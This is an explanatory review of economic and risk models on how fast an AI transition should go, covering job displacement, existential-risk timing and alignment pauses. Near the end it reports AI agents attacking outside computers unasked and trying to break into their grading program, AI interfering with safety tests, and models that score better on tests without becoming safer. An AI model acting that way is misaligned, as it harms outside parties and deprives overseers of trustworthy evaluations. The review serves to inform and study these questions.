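Everyone who quits or loses a job has to search for another. Most of the new openings are in the other group of occupations, where a displaced cognitive worker's search is much less effective than it is among cognitive jobs (about a sixth as effective in normal times). The growing occupations also take time to post openings, which adds to congestion. Unemployment can therefore rise even when firms reduce employment entirely through quits.

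Korinek and colleagues run three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside one's own group (1 = same as inside) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
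| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme scenario, but the table can't show how much of that is due to speed. All three scenarios cover the same years, so the faster ones end with far more automation. Changing occupation is also harder in them.

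Cognitive employment falls 5.5 times as far in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, while cognitive unemployment rises about nine times as much. This apparent congestion is partly an assumption by Korinek and colleagues, who made job changes harder in part because they expect them to be harder when many people search at once.

The result depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be only 2.6 percent, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay took seven years to adjust halfway, their unemployment rate would be 24 percent and their pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI.

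Slow wage adjustment does not necessarily make a fast transition more harmful in total. Suppose full employment requires pay for cognitive work to fall by 40 points relative to other pay. If the required level falls by 10 points a year for four years, actual pay ends up almost 14 points too high. If it falls by 2.5 points a year for sixteen years, actual pay is never more than about 4 points too high, but it stays too high for much longer. Summed over time, the gap between actual and required pay is about 58 point-years in both cases. If unemployment is proportional to this gap, the fast transition causes higher peak unemployment but the same total, which corresponds to p = 1.

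The model by Korinek and colleagues probably understates the harm from displacement. In the model, a worker who moves to the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, but in studies of mass layoffs, lasting pay cuts were the main loss. The model also leaves out the effect of unemployed people spending less. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* models an economy-wide contraction that occurs if AI improves fast, institutions adapt slowly and the government redistributes too little.

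### The same amount of automation in less time

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, comes closer to isolating speed. Fan used the AI model GPT-4o to estimate which of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations AI could do. The total was about 6,000, roughly as many as robots and conventional software could do. That earlier automation spread over about four decades from 1985. Fan simulated what would happen if AI reached the same scale by 2030.

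In this model, everyone has a job, so any harm to workers comes from lower pay. People move most easily to occupations that use similar skills. AI tends to affect similar occupations together, so many of the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move to are exposed too.

| | Past automation, over about 40 years | AI at the same scale by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fall in demand absorbed by people changing occupation | About two-thirds | Less than a third at first, and another third over two decades |
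| Share of the remaining wage loss that workers recover by moving | About half | About a third |

Suppose demand for an occupation falls enough that its relative pay would drop 30 percent if nobody left. With gradual adoption, enough people leave to limit the drop to about 10 percent, and workers recover half of that on average by switching occupations, so the average loss is 5 percent. With rapid adoption, pay initially drops by more than 20 percent. If workers recover a third of that by switching, the average loss is more than 13 percent, although it shrinks as people leave.

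In the rapid case, adoption is about eight times as fast and the initial loss is two to three times as large. If that loss never shrank, p would be about 1.5, but it does shrink, so the implied p is lower. This fits the range of 1.1 to 1.5 suggested by the evidence on mass layoffs, though it is only a rough check because Fan does not report a cumulative total.

Fan holds the scale of automation fixed but not the occupations affected. Robots and software mostly took over manual and routine work, while AI mostly affects cognitive work. Cognitive skills are easier to use in other jobs. In Fan's long-run calculations, which ignore the transition, workers recover about 25 percent of their wage losses from AI by moving to other jobs, compared with 20 percent for earlier automation. The difference in occupations therefore probably does not explain why workers recover less under rapid adoption, and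 it may hide part of the effect of speed.

An earlier model, from *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) by del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, keeps both the scale of automation and the affected occupations the same. It uses records of Americans changing jobs to map how easily people move among 464 occupations, then shifts demand away from those that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had judged easiest to computerise. Everyone in the model works shorter hours, so the total number of jobs stays constant.

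When this shift took 30 years, with most of it happening in about ten, unemployment rose from 5.3 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent. If people could have moved freely between all occupations, it would have risen only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent. Unemployment rose more when the same shift took 20 years and less when it took 40. This comparison isolates the effect of speed, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how high unemployment rises and don't give the total unemployment over each period.

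Their simulations also show that some of the harm falls on people whose own jobs are safe. Long-term unemployment rises among electricians and childcare workers, because people from automated occupations compete for their jobs. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides face the same risk of automation, but long-term unemployment rises by 19 percent among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides, who have better alternatives.

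### When faster automation raises wages

Slower automation is not always better for workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. Automation crowds workers into the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which lowers pay. But automation also makes investment more profitable, and as machines become plentiful, the remaining human work becomes scarcer and more valuable.

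In one version, machines take over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year and never quite finish. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give the following long-run results:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None |

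Below 9 percent, investment keeps up with automation, and faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, investment can't keep up, so faster automation lowers wage growth. Above 18 percent, wages end up no higher than the cost of using a machine for the same work. These growth rates are far higher than any rich country has sustained, so the exact thresholds mean little. The more useful result is that whether slower automation benefits workers depends on whether the economy is above or below the point where wage growth peaks.

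Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy in which machines take over every task after either five or 20 years. Wages collapse after about three years in the faster case. Slower automation delays the collapse but leads to the same end point.

In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A slower advance probably would have avoided much of this harm, because investment could have kept pace.

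A government could also limit automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, the wage-maximising policy starts to restrict automation in year 14 and prevents the wage collapse. It reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy loses almost everything that full automation would have added. The policy changes the end point of the transition, because people permanently keep some of the work. Korinek and Suh assume that workers can change tasks without unemployment or retraining, so their results cover how speed affects wages but not the harm from displacement.

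### What has happened so far

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, who also worked on the three scenarios to 2030, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in July 2026. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. It had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's AI, Claude, than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

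Young people seem to be doing worse. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

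These findings are compatible with McCrory's. Hiring fewer graduates does not put a firm's existing staff out of work, and a graduate who has never worked does not count as unemployed in any occupation. AI may not explain the whole gap, since firms may have cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

If AI is the main cause, the adjustment so far resembles Canada's after its tariff cuts, when industries shrank mostly by hiring fewer newcomers. Cognitive jobs could shrink by up to about 7 percent a year through reduced hiring, at the normal quit rate that Korinek and colleagues use.

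Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. If they are right, workers may have years to adjust even if technical progress is very rapid, and policies on adoption and retraining would help them more than slowing AI research.

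*Organizing Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that workers will always have this time. It attributes the small effects so far partly to AI agents coordinating poorly with one another, even though they are good at many individual tasks. For now, firms therefore use AI alongside people, and employment changes gradually. If agents learn to coordinate well, new firms could operate without human staff. An insurer might need ten years to reorganise its claims department, but its claims staff could lose their jobs sooner if such a firm began competing with it.

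### Where AI differs from earlier shocks

AI could affect far more occupations at once than earlier shocks did. In Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, Chinese competition affected 1.6 percent of American workers and the automation of routine jobs affected about 28 percent. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by the equivalent of about 13 percent of all jobs, mostly within about two years. The studies of mass layoffs may not cover a fall that large and fast, so p could be higher for AI than they suggest.

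A broad shock is not necessarily worse, though. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used different estimates, in which automation was spread much more evenly across occupations, unemployment barely changed because few people had to switch occupations. But that result depends on everyone working shorter hours. If employers in every occupation cut jobs instead, displaced workers would have few occupations to move into.

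Retraining is also riskier when the new job may be automated too. The typing and secretarial jobs that young women took instead of telephone work lasted for decades. But if a translator spends two years training as a paralegal, and AI takes over paralegal work four years after she finishes, she would get at most four years of work from that training.

A worker displaced twice by AI might have done better if both shocks had come at once, as might the factory workers who faced Chinese competition in one industry after another. But this benefit depends on AI progress pausing long enough for people to see which jobs are left. If rapid progress continues, each new job lasts for less time and retraining is less often worthwhile.

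In-person and manual jobs may not stay safe either. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics. If capable robots arrived a few years later, people who had moved into those jobs could lose their work again.

Faster growth could make it much easier to afford compensation for workers. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI. Replacing cognitive workers' lost income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and would leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. Delay also loses more output when growth is this fast. Being one year further back on the same path at the start of 2030 would lower output by about an eighth, so f would be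 far higher than in the trade shocks.

Even without compensation, other people gain about $3.80 for every dollar that cognitive workers lose. But most of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher, while total labour income hardly changes. Under Lehr and Restrepo's assumption, if the winners were on average twice as well off as the losers, a dollar would be worth four times as much to the losers. The losses would then slightly outweigh the gains.

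The gains could also be much smaller. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technical progress with the extreme scenario's obstacles for workers, and assume that the supply of capital grows less readily. Output is then only 7 percent higher in 2030, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. In that case, a country would lose little by adopting AI more slowly.

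## Does getting through the transition quickly lower the risk of catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys nearly all human welfare. Because it can happen only once, we compare fast and slow transitions by the probability that it happens at any point during the transition, rather than by adding up harm over the years as we do for lost earnings.

The argument for speed is that people should spend as few years as possible in a dangerous condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains why this only sometimes helps. It distinguishes state risks, which build up over time, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. Being hit by a large asteroid is a state risk. If building defences takes twice as long, the chance of a collision before they are ready roughly doubles. Switching on the first AI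 far more capable than people is a step risk, because the machine may not do what its makers intended. Switching it on in five years instead of ten does not remove that danger, and may increase it if five years is too short to check the design.

An AI that worked as intended could also reduce state risks, for example by helping to prevent wars or cure new diseases, which is a reason to want it sooner. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, so he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable.

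### How long to wait

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists among the forerunners of his own, combines the two risks. Suppose people could build a superintelligent AI whenever they chose. If it works, it ends all other threats, and if it fails, everyone dies. Until then, each year carries a background hazard h from everything else, such as nuclear war. The one-off risk from the AI is r(t) = r₀e^(−gt), which starts at r₀ and falls at a rate g as safety work proceeds. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

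e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

Waiting reduces the one-off risk, r, at a rate of gr. Waiting also exposes people to the background hazard, h, but that hazard matters only if the AI would have worked, so the rate of loss is h(1 − r). The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, which is when r = h/(g + h).

Take a one-off risk that starts at 10 percent, with g equal to 0.2 a year:

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | One-off risk at launch | Survival if launched now | Survival after the best wait | Survival after 15 years |
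|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 years | 0.5% | 90% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 3.7 years | 4.8% | 90% | 91.8% | 85.6% |

When the background hazard is ten times as high, the best wait is about a quarter as long, and waiting the full 15 years is worse than launching at once. Launching at once is still not the best choice, because at the start each year of waiting reduces the one-off risk by about 2 percentage points and adds about 0.9 points of background risk. With a background hazard of 1 percent, an immediate launch is best only if safety work reduces the one-off risk by less than about 9 percent a year. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 0.9 percent a year.

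The model also shows why governments might hurry more than is good for everyone. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed by a rival would launch once the risk from launching fell to 4.8 percent. If the yearly chance of destruction for humanity as a whole is only 0.1 percent, it would be better to wait until the risk from launching was 0.5 percent.

Binder's g depends only on calendar time. If researchers can make AI safer only by studying more capable systems, delaying those systems would also slow safety work, so waiting would achieve less.

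### When acceleration makes survival more likely

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, look at the whole future course of technology instead of a single launch. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative risk is the sum, over all levels, of:

yearly hazard at that level × years spent at that level

Acceleration can raise the chance of survival by shortening the time people spend at dangerous levels of technology, though it may look reckless at the time because they reach those levels sooner. The chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). If people spend 50 years at levels with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk is 0.5 and their chance of survival is 61 percent. If they spend 25 years there, it is 78 percent.

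Getting through the transition quickly lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it settled at 0.1 percent forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain at any speed. Stopping all progress would also make catastrophe certain eventually, because people would stay forever at a level of technology that carries some danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

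Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to rise at first and then fall as richer societies buy more safety. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. People buy more safety as they get richer because an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

The result holds only if safety spending is effective enough. In the main example, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but halving the share of potential output that people consume cuts the hazard by three-quarters. A society that doubled its technology without consuming any more would halve that share, so its hazard would fall by half overall.

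The value of extra consumption must also fall quickly enough, as measured by a parameter γ (gamma). If γ is above 1, society may survive indefinitely. If it is 1 or less, safety spending never grows fast enough, and catastrophe is certain. Lehr and Restrepo's calibration uses a γ of 2.

With γ at 1.5, growth at 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that skips ten years of technological progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the next ten years account for less than 3 percent of the cumulative risk. If the leap itself added a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 percent, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

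Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that acceleration can raise risk when safety measures improve with time instead of with wealth. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The assumption that safety improves with time is close to Binder's assumption about safety work, and it reverses the conclusion that acceleration lowers risk.

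The main result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. Faster progress in AI alone could bring new dangers sooner without speeding up the vaccines or institutions that would contain them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up some technologies and discouraging others may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace.

*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model tied danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 model ties danger to technology and still produces the curve, so it answers that objection, provided that safety spending is as effective as the model assumes. The model also assumes that governments spend as much on safety as they should, given how much they value the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner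 cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short of this, and concede that bad policy could reverse their result.

### Danger from the pace itself

Some dangers come from developing a technology rather than from having it. In their 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a virology laboratory working at the frontier and an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown. They model such step risks by making the yearly hazard proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta).

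Doubling the pace halves the number of years and multiplies the hazard in each year by 2^ζ, so cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1):

| ζ | Effect on cumulative risk of doubling the pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | None |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |

ζ affects step risk the way p affects job losses in the worked example, and state risk corresponds to f, the harm from each extra year. As with job losses, if ζ is above 1 and there is some state risk, cumulative risk is lowest at a speed between a standstill and the fastest possible pace.

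Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach the same conclusion in the current version of the paper, in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business blog 2PM. They add in the abstract that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM concludes that people can outrun risk, but the passage it quotes allows that they could go too fast.

ζ could be above 1 for the same reason that p is, which is congestion. If inspectors can test ten new AI systems a year and developers release twenty, half of them go untested. If developers had spread the same releases over two years, inspectors could have tested them all. ζ could be below 1 if one precaution covers many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for instance, protects against every laboratory in a city, however many are at work.

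Safety spending may also respond to the pace. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once a society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk unless ζ is above a threshold well over 1. The threshold is 5 with the spending and consumption values from their main example. But this result depends on all precautions working like sewage monitoring. They acknowledge that some, such as protective equipment for each laboratory, do not, and that their model is not a thorough study of the subject.

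Stopping technological development altogether is the safest policy if all the danger comes from new advances, but it makes catastrophe certain in the long run if the danger comes from the present level of technology.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

A society might also accept more risk in return for something it values. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it.

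In a model where each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Americans value it at about six times, and this ratio rises as they get richer. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which increases consumption 55-fold with a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the best choice for either value of γ is not to use AI at all.

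These results concern how far growth should go. If AI doubled both the growth rate and the annual risk, the best policy would stop at the same level of consumption after half as many years, with the same total risk. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, Jones in effect sets ζ to 1.

Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction when AI is introduced. With γ at 2, 10 percent growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even unlimited consumption justifies only 7.1 percent, because people already have most of the benefit they can get from consumption. But if AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, 10 percent growth would justify a risk of up to 29 percent.

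Longer lives are a reason to want AI sooner, but they don't make AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. Jones counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. On that view, the 0.5 percent of people who die each year while waiting for AI can be added to the background hazard. In Binder's example with a hazard of 0.1 percent, adding them shortens the best wait from 15 years to about six. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also prevents all future generations, would wait longer.

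Jones leaves out safety work that makes AI less dangerous over time, but notes that it may be best to delay using AI until that work has lowered the risk.

### Adopting slowly to find out

People may not know whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns this over time, and the best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually.

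A disaster in their model means that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. It damages only the sectors that have adopted the technology, but some of them can't switch back to the old one. Schools, for example, may be unable to stop pupils using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. In the main example, the chance of a disaster is initially 20 percent, and if one happens, it arrives after 20 years on average. Affected sectors then suffer yearly damage worth one to five times their output, and half of them can't switch back.

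Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The probability falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore adopt early, and the others should wait. If the old technology allows growth of 2 percent a year and the new one 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path.

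If the new technology allows growth of 3.8 percent, the best path takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so adoption should be slower when the technology is more promising. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a delay of a few years matters less. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces.

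Firms adopt too quickly in this model because they do not bear all the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. A government could allow the technology at first only in sectors where it can do little harm, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

The case for such slow adoption depends on learning without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster becomes apparent equally soon whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. If people discover harmful uses only through experience, a society that waits learns less, although it could still learn from trials in a few sectors, as countries that privatised gradually could learn from early results.

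The old technology in this model also poses no danger, so people lose only extra output by waiting. If they faced a background risk of catastrophe that the new technology would end, a 40-year wait would carry a 4 percent chance of catastrophe if the annual risk were 0.1 percent, and a 33 percent chance if it were 1 percent.

### What the danger depends on

The models disagree about speed mainly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

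| What the danger depends on | Example | Effect of making the same progress in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent at each level of technology | War between states that already have nuclear weapons | Halves the danger |
| Levels of technology reached | An AI that is equally risky to switch on at any date | None |
| The rate of change, if ζ is above 1 | New AI systems arriving faster than anyone can test them | Increases the danger |
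| Years of safety work or learning before each step | An AI launched before its makers know how to control it | Increases the danger |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result rests on the first row, and Jones's main result rests on the second. Binder's model combines the first and last rows. Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs mostly in the last row, because in it people learn over time whether the technology is safe.

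Advanced AI probably belongs in all four. A capable system already running is a state risk because it has more chances to escape control the longer people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) therefore counts both state and step risk from AI. A slower path increases the total unless people use the extra time for safety research. A pause stops new step risk only while it lasts.

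Gan bases a scenario on judgments from the AI Futures Project. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. A one-year pause at the start adds less than 2 percentage points of risk while it lasts, because the first systems are relatively weak. Safety research during that year reduces all later hazard by 64 percent, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent. But the 40 percent figure is also the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match it, so the scenario is not independent evidence that a pause would work that well.

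In this scenario, the risk of pausing depends heavily on when the pause happens. By the end of the 18 months, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so pausing for one month then would carry more than a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. That figure depends on Gan's assumption that state and step risk contribute equally, but nobody has measured their relative contributions. If nearly all the danger came from the steps, even a late pause would be fairly safe.

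## If alignment work needs time, how fast should one want AI to advance?

In Gan's scenario, the safest time to pause is early, while AI systems are still fairly weak. Bostrom prefers a late pause, after a superintelligent system exists but before anyone uses it widely. Both pauses are meant to allow time for alignment work, the research and engineering to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and society intend. Gan and Bostrom differ on when that work achieves the most and on how dangerous a finished system is before it is widely used.

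### When an extra year helps most

Bostrom expects alignment work to make moderate progress before the critical system exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how the final one will work. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months as they examine it under controlled conditions. Progress then stays fast for about a year, partly because the system can help. After that it slows to roughly its earlier rate for several years as the easier problems run out, and eventually almost stops.

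Suppose a new system has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone if its developers launch it as soon as it is ready. Three months of study cut the risk to 20 percent, another year cuts it to 10, and after that it falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year. The first 15 months remove 30 percentage points of risk, and the next year removes one. If a year of preparation before the system existed also cut the risk by a tenth, the risk after the same 15-month pause would be 9 percent instead of 10.

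Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But nobody has had a superintelligent system to study, so the burst of progress he expects is a guess, though a reasonable one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar argument about today's models. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the most useful period for alignment work may have begun well before superintelligence.

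### How long should a pause last?

Bostrom judges when to launch superintelligence by how long people alive today can expect to live, and leaves out everyone who might be born later (a "person-affecting" view). He assumes that people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it succeeds, because medicine could then keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

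People can also wait while AI becomes safer. Bostrom's basic formula gives these best waits:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

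When safety work is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and the wait is short. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme. Under the formula, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still large. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that time comes once the chance of killing everyone is down to 19 percent.

Bostrom makes waiting look more harmful than it is by assuming that everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, a rate he uses because it gives an average of 40 remaining years. But he also reports that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The actual rate is lower because most people are fairly young and their deaths are decades away. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months at the 2.5 percent death rate, but more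 than ten years at 0.8 percent.

The earlier example, with its 40 percent risk and early burst of safety progress, shows how much depends on what one counts as the harm from waiting. The last row uses Binder's model, which considers only whether humanity survives:

| Harm from each extra year | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die | 15 months | 10% |
| 0.8% of people die | About 5 years | 6% |
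| 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe | About 24 years | 1% |

All three rows support a pause once the system exists, but only the first gives a reason to hurry before then. In the other two, people want some years of slow safety progress anyway, and in this example those years reduce the risk equally whether they come before or after the system exists. The advantage of taking them beforehand is that there is no finished system for a spy to steal or an impatient executive to launch.

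Bostrom's fuller models discount future years, usually by 3 percent a year. They also assume that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, and they give less weight to each extra year of a very long life. When the models include changes in the pace of safety work, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. If ordinary deaths almost stopped, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent as well, it would be much longer if the risk was still high. The short pauses therefore depend a lot on discounting and on safety work slowing down soon.

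In some versions, the best plan also speeds up development. In one case where the system would otherwise be ready in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later launch. In Gavin's model of unemployment, the same priority favoured gradual reform.

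Critics object mainly to the person-affecting premise. Most people want their grandchildren to be born and humanity to continue, so a calculation based on their own remaining years leaves out much of what they would lose. Critics also point out that the models ignore outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Superintelligence also may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait, but he treats this as a variation instead of giving it a probability in the main analysis. He presents the paper as an analysis of one perspective and says it does not by itself support any particular policy.

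### Launching when the tests allow it

Bostrom also models a pause with no fixed length, in which developers keep testing the system and launch it when the results are good enough. In this model, a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time.

If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 20 percent risk would be 64 times as likely to pass three in a row as one with an 80 percent risk. But a system with a 10 percent risk would be only 1.4 times as likely to pass as one with a 20 percent risk. Tests like these can identify terrible systems, but they are little help in judging whether a decent one is safe enough.

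Real tests could be less informative than this if the AI interferes with them. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents attacked outside computers without being asked and tried to break into the program grading their performance.

### Learning from weaker systems

Many people who want a slow takeoff want time to learn from AI that is powerful but not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that such systems would probably exist for years before far more powerful ones. If he is right, developers can make mistakes with the weaker systems and fix them, and governments can see what AI does before it becomes hard to control.

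Christiano also pointed out that a slower takeoff means AI has large effects sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 in two futures, but AI changes little until 2039 in the first and does half of all office work by 2035 in the second. The second takeoff is slower, but it displaces office workers years earlier. Someone who wants a slow takeoff may therefore welcome current AI progress that someone who wants a long timeline would oppose.

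William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry about institutions as well as alignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. AI advice could help leaders decide faster, but elections and treaty negotiations would still take months or years. A slower takeoff would therefore be useful even if every AI system did what its developers intended.

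Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, rather than a race or a brief pause. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first system able to overpower people, and that nobody would get a second try. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineering more capable researchers.

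If they are right, Bostrom's pause comes too late, because the system that researchers need to study can already kill them. A short pause before that point would leave the problem unsolved. They disagree with Christiano largely about how well lessons from one system carry over to a stronger one, which researchers can partly test on existing models.

### Does extra time make AI safer?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested what kind of training changes a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it trained on. They report that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to almost zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why.

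When Kutasov and colleagues instead trained directly on cases resembling the test, the models scored better on it but did no better in separate audits. A developer who used only that test would have thought the models were much safer than they were. The experiments show that research can find better methods, and that extra time can raise test scores without making models safer.

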